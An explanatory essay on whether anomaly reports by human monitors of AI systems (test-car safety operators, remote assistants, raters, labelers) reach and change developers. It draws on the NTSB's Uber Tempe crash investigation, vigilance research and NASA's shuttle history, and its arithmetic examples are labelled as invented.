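# Whether frontline human monitors' anomaly reports reach and change AI developers

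## The people who monitor AI systems and the path their reports take

Companies that build AI systems pay people to watch them. Some sit in test cars, ready to take the wheel. Others advise driverless cars from an office, label video, score a chatbot's answers, or try to provoke a model into producing something harmful. These people are frontline monitors, meaning they watch, rate or probe an AI system's behaviour but have no authority over its design or release. They are often the first to see a system go wrong. An anomaly report is any record in which a monitor notes that the system did something unexpected or unsafe. Because monitors cannot fix the system themselves, much depends on whether they make these reports and whether the reports reach someone who can.

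In the best-known case, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, while an employee assigned to watch the road sat in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), remains one of the few public documents to describe in detail how a developer organised its monitors. There is less public information about the monitoring of chatbots, and much of it comes from workers, unions and reporters.

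### Who the monitors are and what they can record

In a test car the monitor is a safety operator, or backup driver, who must watch the road and take over if the automated system fails. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 of them, under 16 supervisors, at the time of the crash. Safety operators see how the car behaves, the traffic around it and what happened just before a problem, but they cannot write much while watching the road. They can instead record a tag, which is a short coded report. Uber's tablet allowed one or two touches for this while the car was moving. A longer account has to wait until the car has stopped. *Remote Vehicle Safety Operator*, a job advertisement from the British self-driving company Wayve, lists reporting safety issues and giving feedback to research teams and engineers among the operator's duties. The advertisement shows what the employer wants from the role, but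 not what the engineers do with the feedback.

When a company takes the operator out of the car, part of the work moves to remote assistants, who advise the car when its software cannot determine how to proceed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers seven companies gave him in 2026, found that all seven use remote assistants and refused to disclose how often the assistants step in. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and Tesla told the senator that their assistants are employees. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about half of its assistants in the Philippines, where it supervises them together with outside vendors.

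Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The assistants respond to requests from the cars' software rather than watching the cars continuously. For each request, an assistant looks at the scene, gives advice and goes on to the next one, usually within seconds. The software therefore determines what the assistants see. If it misclassifies a hazard as an ordinary stretch of road, nothing triggers a request, and the assistants never learn of the error.

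This work is mostly recorded automatically. Waymo logs every interaction. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, adds each piece of advice to the vehicle's log and generates tickets for review. Such logs record what the assistant advised, but not necessarily the assistant's opinion that the car had behaved oddly. Of the seven companies, only Aurora described a channel through which staff can report a safety concern.

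Raters and labelers score or annotate an AI system's outputs or recordings, often as employees of a contractor. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers that a union and an advocacy group ran in 2025, identified 28 vendors. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so their percentages may not hold for data workers in general, but the survey clearly shows the layers of employers. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, assigns workers to support Google engineers on projects that include the Gemini assistant, according to The Nation (2025). It hires some of its workers directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. A rater typically sees a prompt and one or two answers, and can record whatever the rating form has a field for.

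Tesla keeps its labelers in-house. According to Reuters (2026), which interviewed nine former labelers and a former engineer, hundreds of labelers in a Utah office annotate clips from cars using Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance feature, and escalate problems to engineers. They see only the clips managers assign to them, and footage of near-misses with pedestrians goes mainly to a separate team with special permissions. A labeler may therefore know what went wrong in one clip without knowing how often it happens.

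A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail so that the developer can fix the failure or weigh it before release. Some red-teamers are the developer's own staff or invited specialists, while others are contract workers on the same platforms as the raters. Their records are unusually good because an engineer can use the prompt and response to reproduce the fault. One former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about two-hour slots in which workers had to keep probing until the model broke, and were not paid if it didn't. This is only one worker's account, but anyone on those terms would have a strong incentive to report the first failure they found rather than spend the two hours looking for a more serious one that was harder to find.

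### Ratings, anomaly reports and concerns

Most of what monitors write down is routine ratings, the scores or labels that the job requires for every item, such as which of two answers is better or whether an object is a cyclist. Developers pool these ratings by the thousand, and they can shape the next version of a model without an engineer looking at any of them. An anomaly report, by contrast, describes one event, such as a car braking hard for a shadow, and has no effect until somebody reads it.

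Monitors also have concerns about how the company runs the programme, such as shifts that are too long for anyone to stay alert or a launch date that leaves no time to test at night. An engineer can do little about these concerns, because addressing them is up to the managers who control staffing or the schedule. After the Tempe crash, Uber's division set up a separate route for such cases, which it called "concern reporting". The NTSB noted that any employee could use it to raise an issue and request a halt to testing.

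Confusing the three muddles the argument about whether developers listen, because a company can truthfully say that it uses millions of human judgments and still never read an anomaly report. It also loses information when the judgments are collected. Suppose a rater sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, but the form offers only a scale from one to five. If the rater gives that answer a one and a colleague gives a one to a dull poem, the two scores are identical in the pooled data.

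Managers may make this worse. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes a widespread view of annotators as adversaries who may "game" the system by doing careless work for pay. A manager who holds this view will mistake an unusual score for careless work. The paper recommends that managers treat errors and disagreement among workers as information and discuss them with the workers.

### The steps between a fault and a fix

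A monitor must first notice the fault, which requires paying attention and seeing the right clip or stretch of road. The monitor must then record it, which takes effort at a bad moment. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of crowdworkers who handle harmful content for AI projects, found that some workers said they might be too tired or traumatized after a task to give feedback. One suggested that paying for feedback would let people take their time over it.

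The next step is triage, which determines which reports people read, how serious each one is and who must deal with it. Large developers have staff for this. Another job advertisement, for Waymo's *Software Quality Operations Specialist, Safety Evaluation*, describes a team that triages driving events and looks for new issues in the field. A report that passes triage needs an owner, a named person or team responsible for dealing with it. Ownership is hard to settle when the monitor and the engineer work for different firms, and harder still when the report comes from an outsider. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, notes that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that anyone who finds a flaw affecting many systems must write to each company separately.

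The owner may then act on the report, and finally someone may reply to the monitor. Several workers in *Worker Discretion Advised* thought it important to get a reply when they raised problems with the warnings on disturbing tasks. A reply doesn't fix the reported fault, but it probably affects whether the same person reports the next one.

A report *reaches* a developer when someone with authority over the system reads it. Storing it in a database does not count, nor does having a supervisor at a staffing firm read it. In most arrangements, a report reaches the developer when its owner opens it, or earlier if the person who triages it has authority over the system. A report *changes* a developer when it leads the developer to alter the system, the testing plan or a release decision.

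Reports often reach developers without leading to change, even when no one conspires to suppress them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a way to pool users' reports about AI systems, acknowledges that developers are not necessarily bound to address the problems such reports identify. Five former Tesla employees told Reuters that clips regularly showed cars speeding, and that engineers and others up the chain treated this as a low-priority problem. The problem had reached people who could change the software.

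Retraining or dismissing a monitor falls outside the definition of change because it does not alter the AI system. May Mobility, for example, reviews its records for sessions that a remote assistant could have handled better. It then builds a training simulation from the event, counsels the assistant and, if the problem persists, dismisses the assistant. Even when a company does fix the car after a report, this does not prove that the report led to the fix, since the car's own logs or a customer's complaint may have prompted it.

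### How reports get lost

None of the seven driving companies told the senator how many reports its staff file or what becomes of them, so the percentages in this table are invented for illustration. Each one applies to the cases remaining after the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Left of 100 anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor notices it | 60% | 60 |
| The monitor records it | 50% | 30 |
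| It gets through triage | 30% | 9 |
| It gets an owner | 50% | 4.5 |
| The owner acts on it | 50% | 2.25 |

The last figure is the product of the five shares: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225. About 2 anomalies in 100 lead to a change, even though each department could defend its own rate. If every step passed 90% of cases, only 59 in 100 would lead to a change. For half of them to do so, each step would have to pass about 87%.

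The rate at which anomalies lead to changes depends heavily on the denominator. If owners read what they receive, 4.5 reports reach the developer and half of those lead to a change. A company that counted only the reports its engineers had opened could correctly say that it acts on 50% of them. As a share of the 60 anomalies the monitors noticed, the figure is below 4%.

Repeated sightings make a fault more likely to be fixed. If each sighting has an independent 2.25% chance of leading to a change, the probability that at least one does is about 90% for a fault seen 100 times and about 20% for a fault seen ten times. Frequent faults would therefore tend to get fixed and rare ones would not, however serious. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because if triage discards a whole category of report, more reports in that category won't lead to a change.

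### Why somebody has to filter

Reading every report is difficult for developers because most reports can be false alarms even when the monitors are good. In a second invented example, a system produces a million outputs, of which 100 contain a serious fault. The monitors catch 60% of the serious faults and wrongly flag only 1% of the other 999,900 outputs. The developer receives 10,059 reports, of which 60, or about 0.6%, are real and 9,999 are false alarms. An engineer who reads 500 of them at random will find about three real faults.

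In this example, false alarms far outnumber real faults because serious faults are rare, not because anyone has done a bad job. Even so, an engineer who has just read a hundred reports without finding a serious fault may start to think poorly of the people who write them.

The company could pay people to read all 10,059 reports. At five minutes each, this would take one reader about 838 hours, or roughly five months of work, which a large developer can afford. But the readers would then have to decide which reports to pass on to an engineer, and they would have to reject most of them because more than 99 in 100 call for no repair. Since some filtering is unavoidable at any budget, the useful question is which reports the filter removes.

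If triage discards 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real faults, about 1,054 reports remain, 54 of them real. The engineer who reads 500 now finds about 26 faults instead of three, though triage has also discarded six real ones. If triage instead keeps one report in ten for reasons unrelated to severity, for instance by choosing those from the monitors with the fastest completion times, about 1,006 remain, six of them real, and the engineer again finds about three. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two filters apart, since each discards roughly nine reports in ten. The company can tell them apart only if it pays someone to read a sample of the discards.

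## Three views on whether frontline reports change anything

Developers hold that monitors' reports collectively help improve their systems, even when no single reporter sees a result. Data workers, unions and former insiders hold that schedules, contracting and fear keep important reports from getting through. Many specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that a person watching a mostly reliable system will notice its rare faults. If they are right, developers should rely mainly on logs and automatic monitoring.

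All three views could be true of the same company, because they concern different steps between a fault and its fix. But they imply different remedies, since better logs won't help a labeler who is afraid to report a fault.

### The developers' case: reports work in bulk

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had told people rating Gemini's answers to stop skipping prompts that required expertise they lacked. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) included a reply from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara. McNamara said that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly change Google's algorithms but "in aggregate" help the company measure how well its systems work.

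This claim is narrower than the claim that reports improve the product, since it treats the ratings as a measuring instrument. The statistics behind it are sound. Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, and a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one by 0.05 points on average. A rater who scores 100 answers from each version can't reliably detect this. The standard error of the difference, or the typical chance gap between the two averages, is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14, nearly three times the improvement. With 10,000 ratings of each version, pooled from many raters, it shrinks to 0.014, and the improvement is clear. No rater could have detected it alone, so a rater who never sees a result has only weak evidence that the ratings go to waste.

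Developers can also defend refusing to act on single reports, since it makes sense to wait for a pattern when a repair has risks of its own. For example, an engineer who adjusted a car's braking after every complaint about a needless stop might make the car slower to stop for a person.

The same arithmetic shows that the argument fails for rare problems. Suppose the new version gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, and raters score each of those answers one instead of four. The average falls by 0.0003 points. Google would need about 89 million ratings of each version for that drop to reach even twice the standard error. It could look at the lowest scores instead of the average, but if 1% of answers score one for ordinary reasons, then 10,000 ratings will contain about 100 of those and a single dangerous answer. Google can find the dangerous one only if someone writes down what was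 wrong with it and someone else reads the comment.

Aggregation therefore justifies relying on ratings for faults common enough to move a total, but it does little to justify the way a company treats anomaly reports. For example, GlobalLogic's revised rule requires raters without the relevant expertise to rate the parts they understand and add a note about the expertise they lack. If the score enters the total without the note, an amateur's guess about a drug interaction counts as much as a pharmacist's judgement.

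### The workers' case: the important reports drop out

AWU-CWA and TechEquity call data workers "a first line of defense" and argue that their lack of control over the work leads to "higher-risk AI systems". In their survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

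On that wage, a worker who spends three unpaid minutes explaining why an answer is dangerous gives up 75 cents, or an hour's pay for every 20 explanations. That is little money for a developer, but 86% of the respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The two organisations also want workers to be free to organise without fear of violating "restrictive non-disclosure agreements". Such an agreement does not necessarily prevent a rater from reporting a fault to a supervisor, but it matters more if the supervisor does nothing and the rater considers telling someone else.

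These figures on working conditions give good reason to expect that workers leave some reports unwritten, but they don't show how many, or that the unwritten reports were more serious than the rest. Older theory about organisations can support the workers' case about what happens after somebody does speak up.

Ron Westrum, a sociologist, classified organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. Geraghty's *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies* reproduces a version of his table, in which power-oriented or "pathological" organisations punish messengers, rule-oriented or "bureaucratic" ones neglect them, and performance-oriented or "generative" ones train people to bring news. After a failure, pathological organisations look for a scapegoat, bureaucratic ones seek justice, and generative ones look for an explanation. Westrum traces these habits to leaders, because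 staff learn from rewards and punishments what their leaders want to hear.

Westrum also distinguished six responses to an anomaly, and the consulting firm Excella defines each in one line. The right-hand column uses an invented example in which a safety operator reports that a test car did not slow down for a child on a scooter.

| Response | Meaning | What the company does about the scooter |
|---|---|---|
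| Suppression | Harm or stop the messenger | Disciplines the operator for a late takeover |
| Encapsulation | Isolate the messenger | Moves the operator to a closed track |
| Public relations | Put the message "in context" | Points to the thousands of miles without a collision |
| Local fix | Repair the present case only | Lowers the speed limit on that street |
| Global fix | Repair the problem wherever it exists | Retrains the software to recognise scooters |
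| Inquiry | Look for root causes | Asks why no test had ever included a scooter |

Even lowering the limit on one street counts as a change to the system, so a company could report many changes and still have learned very little.

Westrum's scheme gives workers a vocabulary for what they describe, though most of its support comes from case studies. It is also somewhat circular. If an organisation counts as pathological partly because it punishes messengers, calling it pathological does not explain the punishment.

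A warning can fail even without fear, as one did at the US space agency NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built its booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find misconduct by calculating managers, but found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had consistently followed it.

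The failure developed more slowly. NASA had seen O-ring damage for years, and before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, it had also seen foam break off the fuel tank. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to treat both as acceptable, a process known as the "normalization of deviance". Some warning signs were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became routine. Engineers took its regularity as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and each safe return strengthened that belief.

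Schedules also affected how NASA handled problems. It stopped flights to repair clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but would not give up the time and money to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. If AI developers behave the same way, they are most likely to neglect ambiguous reports about faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Former Tesla employees described seeing speeding in clip after clip, which engineers treated as a low priority. This may be an example, but the employees' account is too limited to show that Tesla's engineers reasoned as NASA's did.

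Vaughan's other idea, "structural secrecy", concerns senior administrators, who depended on the project teams for both the data and the analysis. Nobody hid the problems with the O-rings and the foam, which everyone at NASA knew about. But when a team judged an anomaly safe to fly with, that judgement went up through a four-level review and became the starting point for the next assessment. The review was formal, adversarial and open to all, yet it still ratified the teams' conclusions. An AI company executive who sees only a summary of the reports that triage kept is in much the same position.

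After Challenger, NASA began to record all anomalies and track trends, and let engineers take part at every level of the review. It also created a new safety office. But the safety staff at each NASA centre still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the other improvements. The Columbia accident happened 17 years after Challenger and had much the same organisational causes.

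This history supports the workers' claim that production pressure can lead an organisation to disregard warnings. But the engineers' warnings had reached people with authority over the shuttle, so protecting the people who raised them would not have been enough. Vaughan's evidence is also limited because both cases ended in disaster. Organisations tolerate many anomalies that never hurt anybody, and two disasters are not enough to establish how often this tolerance turns out badly.

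### The human-factors case: people miss rare faults

*Death By Uber 4*, by the human factors writer Marc Green, discusses the Tempe safety operator, whose car had already completed the same route 72 times. Green rejects the idea that a person could watch such a road with full attention throughout: "No one can do it." Green also objects to the term "automation complacency", the common name for the drop in attention when a person oversees a machine that is usually right, because it "places the fault in the human's head rather than the circumstances".

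The experiments behind this position began with a radar problem in the Second World War. British airborne observers looking for German submarines missed more of them as their flights went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Observers watched a pointer move like a clock hand around a white background and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. A watch lasted two hours, with about 12 double jumps per half-hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. If the pointer moved once a second, about one movement in 150 was a double jump.

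The observers' accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews in a review for the US National Research Council. Many later experiments found the same decline, and at least half of it usually occurs in the first 15 minutes.

What declines is less obvious than it looks. Researchers separate an observer's sensitivity, or ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, from the observer's criterion, or willingness to say "yes". Sensitivity is

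d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose an observer starts a shift by catching 84% of signals and raising a false alarm on 16% of non-signals. Then d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later the same observer catches only 50% of signals and raises a false alarm on 2.3% of non-signals, so d′ is 0 − (−2), which is again 2. This observer misses far more signals than before and can still tell the two apart equally well. The only difference is that it now takes more evidence to get a "yes".

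Many experiments have found this pattern. *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes much of the decline to a more cautious criterion and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks. The recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review have somewhat mixed results on sensitivity, but they consistently point to caution and lapses of attention.

This matters for the workers' case because the criterion depends partly on the consequences of right and wrong answers. A monitor whose supervisor complains about false alarms will probably report fewer anomalies and miss more real ones. Someone who saw only the reports would blame poor eyesight or inattention. Some of what looks like a limit of human attention may therefore be a response to how an employer treats reports.

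People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They spotted 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

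A serious fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would belong with the rarest of those items. In the invented chain of steps from anomaly to change, monitors notice 60% of anomalies. If they noticed 27%, as they might with such rare faults, about one anomaly in 100 would lead to a change, rather than two in 100.

Experience does not remove the effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare. But some of the misses may be mistakes in responding. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who seldom see a target get into the habit of answering too fast, and that they catch many of their own mistakes if they can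 correct the last answer. A rating form that locks on submission would prevent those corrections. Slowing people down is apparently not an adequate substitute, since it did not help when Wolfe and colleagues tried it in a later study.

Automation adds another source of inattention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when people have several things to do and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Filing a report is itself a manual task, so a safety operator who looks down to tag one anomaly is less likely to see another while doing so.

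These results may apply only partly to people who watch AI systems. In most of the experiments, people looked for letters, weapons or jumps of a pointer, and they knew what a signal would look like. A monitor may have to recognise a kind of error that nobody has described, which is presumably harder. But Green cites research on automated driving in which people spent more and more time on other activities as they came to trust the system. The results fit safety operators best, because they wait for rare events on a familiar road. Raters have to judge every item and may see poor answers all day, so their attention is less likely to drift. For them, the effect of rarity should be strongest for unusual faults, such as a subtle error in an otherwise excellent answer.

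Even if this research is entirely correct, it does not show that developers should rely on logs instead of human reports. Logging avoids the problems of tired monitors and monitors who fear their supervisors. But logs record faults along with everything else, so some rule must pick the faults out. If the car's software mistakes a hazard for open road, the log will show open road. A second, independent system could catch the error if it does not share the first one's blind spots. Automatic monitoring therefore works best for faults that engineers already know how to define, such as hard braking or speeding.

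### What crew size, shift length and feedback can do

Employers decide how many monitors watch, for how long, and whether anyone tells them what they missed. If these choices affect performance, employers are partly responsible for poor detection, and replacing the monitors with logs is not the only remedy.

Adding a second monitor does not reliably improve detection, although two people who each miss 30% of faults would both miss only 9% if their misses were independent. In the studies that *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews, some teams did better than lone monitors, others did no better, and one set of teams did worse. In one experiment, a companion improved a monitor's performance only when the companion could see how well the monitor was doing, which may explain the mixed results.

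Evidence from visual search is just as divided. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists pairs of searchers among seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, six of which failed. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which a second reader did reduce the effect of rarity. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known answers gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen. None of this justifies a confident claim that a second observer makes up for a tired first one. In a test car, though, the second person can write the reports while the first keeps watching the road, a division of labour the laboratory pairs had no need for. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about competing tasks, this should help.

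Shorter shifts have firmer support, within limits. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which soldiers spent three hours on simulated sentry duty, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. They detected the targets more slowly over time, and the experimenters recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. But if at least half of the usual decline comes in the first 15 minutes, an hour-long shift would still run well past the steepest part of it. Rest also matters. In another study, which used a simulated radar, detections fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours.

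The best recent evidence is for feedback. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among 12 shapes, most of them offset Ls. The students did 250 ordinary trials without feedback, and 10% of these contained a T. In one condition, the experimenters scattered 50 extra trials with a T among the ordinary ones and circled the T afterwards. In another, they put 50 extra trials in a block halfway through, half of them with a T. Both methods raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that no T was there, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

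Airports already do something similar with screening machines that project fictitious weapons into images of real bags and alert screeners as soon as they find one. A developer could plant known faults in a rater's queue in the same way. This would also help determine whether missing reports come from poor detection or reluctance to report, because the developer would know which faults it had shown the raters.

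The later experiments in the series showed a limit of the method. When students searched for two letters, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter had appeared in the extra trials. The extra trials, rather than the feedback itself, produced the benefit, apparently by making the target seem more common, so that people searched for its features. A rater who keeps seeing planted medical errors would thus get better at finding medical errors, but there is little reason to expect improvement on an entirely new kind of fault. Automatic monitoring has the same weakness. An alert person with room to write would be most useful for faults that nobody has thought of, but the evidence that such a person will notice a fault is weakest for faults of that kind.

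### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether monitors notice faults, and it depends partly on which faults count. Former Tesla labelers easily noticed speeding because they saw it all the time, whereas the laboratory results concern events that hardly ever happen. If common faults cause most of the harm, the workers are right to complain that developers already have the information they need. But if most of the harm comes from rare faults, even a company that treats its monitors perfectly could fail to hear about a fatal one. A lack of reports is consistent with either possibility.

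People also disagree about what the form should include. Scores are enough for a developer who wants to compare two versions of a chatbot, but workers need space to explain what a score leaves out. Human-factors research gives a reason to keep the form short for anyone watching a road, since every extra field on the screen takes attention from the next hazard. Entering a short tag and then writing a longer account once the car has stopped might satisfy both concerns, but only if the employer pays for the writing time.

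Developers say they should set priorities because their engineers can see the whole system and know what a repair might break. Workers reply that the people who rank the reports are also responsible for meeting the schedule. Vaughan's study supports this objection without implying bad faith, since NASA's engineers sincerely believed in their assessments. Automatic monitoring would not remove the conflict. Somebody still has to choose how hard a car must brake to trigger an alert, and a manager under pressure to launch can raise that threshold as easily as ignore a report.

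People in the three camps also disagree, less visibly, about the burden of reporting. A developer who regards feedback as part of the job sees no cost beyond the wages already paid. A contract worker may count the unpaid minutes and the risk of losing access to tasks. Signal detection theory can connect this dispute with the one about noticing faults. If a false alarm has any downside for monitors, they should report more cautiously and miss more real faults. Measuring this effect among people who monitor AI systems would show how much of their apparent weakness an employer could remove by treating reports differently.

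Finally, the parties differ over whether anyone outside the company can check whether it acts on reports. Google can say that ratings help in aggregate, but Google holds the totals. Non-disclosure agreements discourage raters from describing individual cases, and a car's logs belong to the firm that runs it. NASA's experience suggests that letting outsiders in is not enough. The agency had an independent external safety panel, but the panel inspected infrequently, and safety staff heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious. To test a developer's claim that it acts on its monitors' reports, an outsider would need to see the reports that the developer's staff had judged unimportant.

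## What Uber's test operators could report before the Tempe crash

Outsiders seldom see an AI developer's internal reports. After the Tempe crash, however, NTSB investigators obtained the car's sensor data, a recording of everything on the operator's tablet and the crash history of Uber's test fleet, and they interviewed operators. Former employees later gave accounts to reporters. These sources describe in some detail how Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that built the cars, collected its operators' observations, but they contain much less about what the engineers did with them.

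### The crash

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV was driving itself north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other" (its label for an unknown object), and switched between the two several times. It changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, then to "other", then back to "bicycle".

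Each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that bicycles would stay in their lane, so it didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car had about 22 metres left, and it needed at least 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed. Uber's engineers had also programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, which gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over. But the operator got no alert when that second began. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

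According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whom Arizona later prosecuted, looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. For nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car had been moving on public roads, she had been looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest glance there lasted 26.5 seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, deny that she was watching it.

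Uber's tablet recorded no touch in the 19 minutes before the crash and displayed nothing that called for one. These records do not support Vasquez's statement to investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, which would have meant that the company's reporting tool distracted her. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors.

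### What an operator could enter

According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the duties of Uber's operators included completing driving reports for the engineers, giving feedback on the system's performance and tagging "errors or near misses" on a tablet.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what an operator could tag while the car was moving: an outside event of interest, such as a stopped school bus; an unusual action by the automated system; or a problem with equipment in the car. When an operator took over from the system, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for other takeovers, usually made because the system was behaving oddly. Uber told operators to press one of the icons if possible, and to report the takeover to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing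 the route.

At 45 mph a car covers about 660 feet in ten seconds, and a driver who has just escaped a hazard has good reason to keep both hands on the wheel. If an operator missed the icons, the car's data presumably still showed the takeover, but not how serious the operator judged it to be.

A tag contained very little information, but it didn't need much because the car's cameras recorded continuously and Uber's staff regularly reviewed segments of the video. An engineer could open the recording at the tagged moment and see both the road and the software's interpretation of it. This design is sensible for someone who can't write while watching traffic, but it works less well when the fault is that the car did nothing. If an operator tagged an unusual action because the car failed to slow down, the engineer would have to guess which person or vehicle in view it should have slowed down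 for.

Vasquez used the tool on the night of the crash. About 19 minutes before impact, the system itself alerted her that it was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, tagged the event, and switched the system back on ten seconds after taking over.

Uber's expectations about when operators should take over were not entirely consistent. In its account of emergency braking, the NTSB notes that operators were to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. The operations report describes a broader duty to take the wheel for any unsafe manoeuvre, such as running a red light or drifting into another lane. An operator who followed the narrower rule would not take over for a misclassification that looked harmless. Since the icons appeared only after a takeover, the tablet would not prompt the operator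 to report it, and Uber would get a report only if the operator thought to tag the event anyway.

Operators could fill some of these gaps in conversation. They attended a daily briefing on the latest tests and software, and each shift ended with a debrief with a supervisor that usually lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Uber's 254 Tempe operators worked in ten teams. If a whole team of about 25 attended together, a 15-minute debrief allowed 36 seconds per person. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) gives a more favourable account, in which everyone gave feedback at the debriefs and managers were approachable. One supervisor recalled that Vasquez would go to her manager's desk with observations about the cars or suggestions. But Uber did its core development in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, so a supervisor usually had to pass on a remark made in Tempe before it could change the software.

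Uber employed triage analysts to review the incidents that operators tagged. One former analyst in Pittsburgh told Wired that he was baffled by how many loops the cars were driving. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees, reported that software team leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week. Jon Thomason, the vice president of software, set priorities at a regular triage meeting. A two-hour meeting would allow half a minute for each of 240 problems, so the analysts and team leaders must have dealt with most of them elsewhere. Thomason had the authority to order fixes for the problems that reached him.

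Problems with tree branches came up at this meeting for weeks. Employees told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook branches' shadows for moving objects, and that the cars then stopped or called for remote help. Thomason eventually lost patience and demanded a fix. An Uber spokesperson said the cars stopped for actual branches in the road, not shadows. Either way, the problem got a senior executive's attention, but it is unclear whether operators' tags or the cars' own data put it on the agenda.

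### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began training in the summer of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and made notes on anything unexpected. According to Wired, the driver called out obstacles and signs, such as a cyclist ahead or a pedestrian on the left, and the tagger checked on the laptop whether the system had detected each one.

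This routine could expose faults that can't be seen through the windscreen. Suppose the software fails to recognise a pedestrian waiting on the kerb. If she stays there, the car drives past normally, and an operator watching only the road has nothing to report. A tagger who compares the driver's call with the laptop might catch the error before it causes harm.

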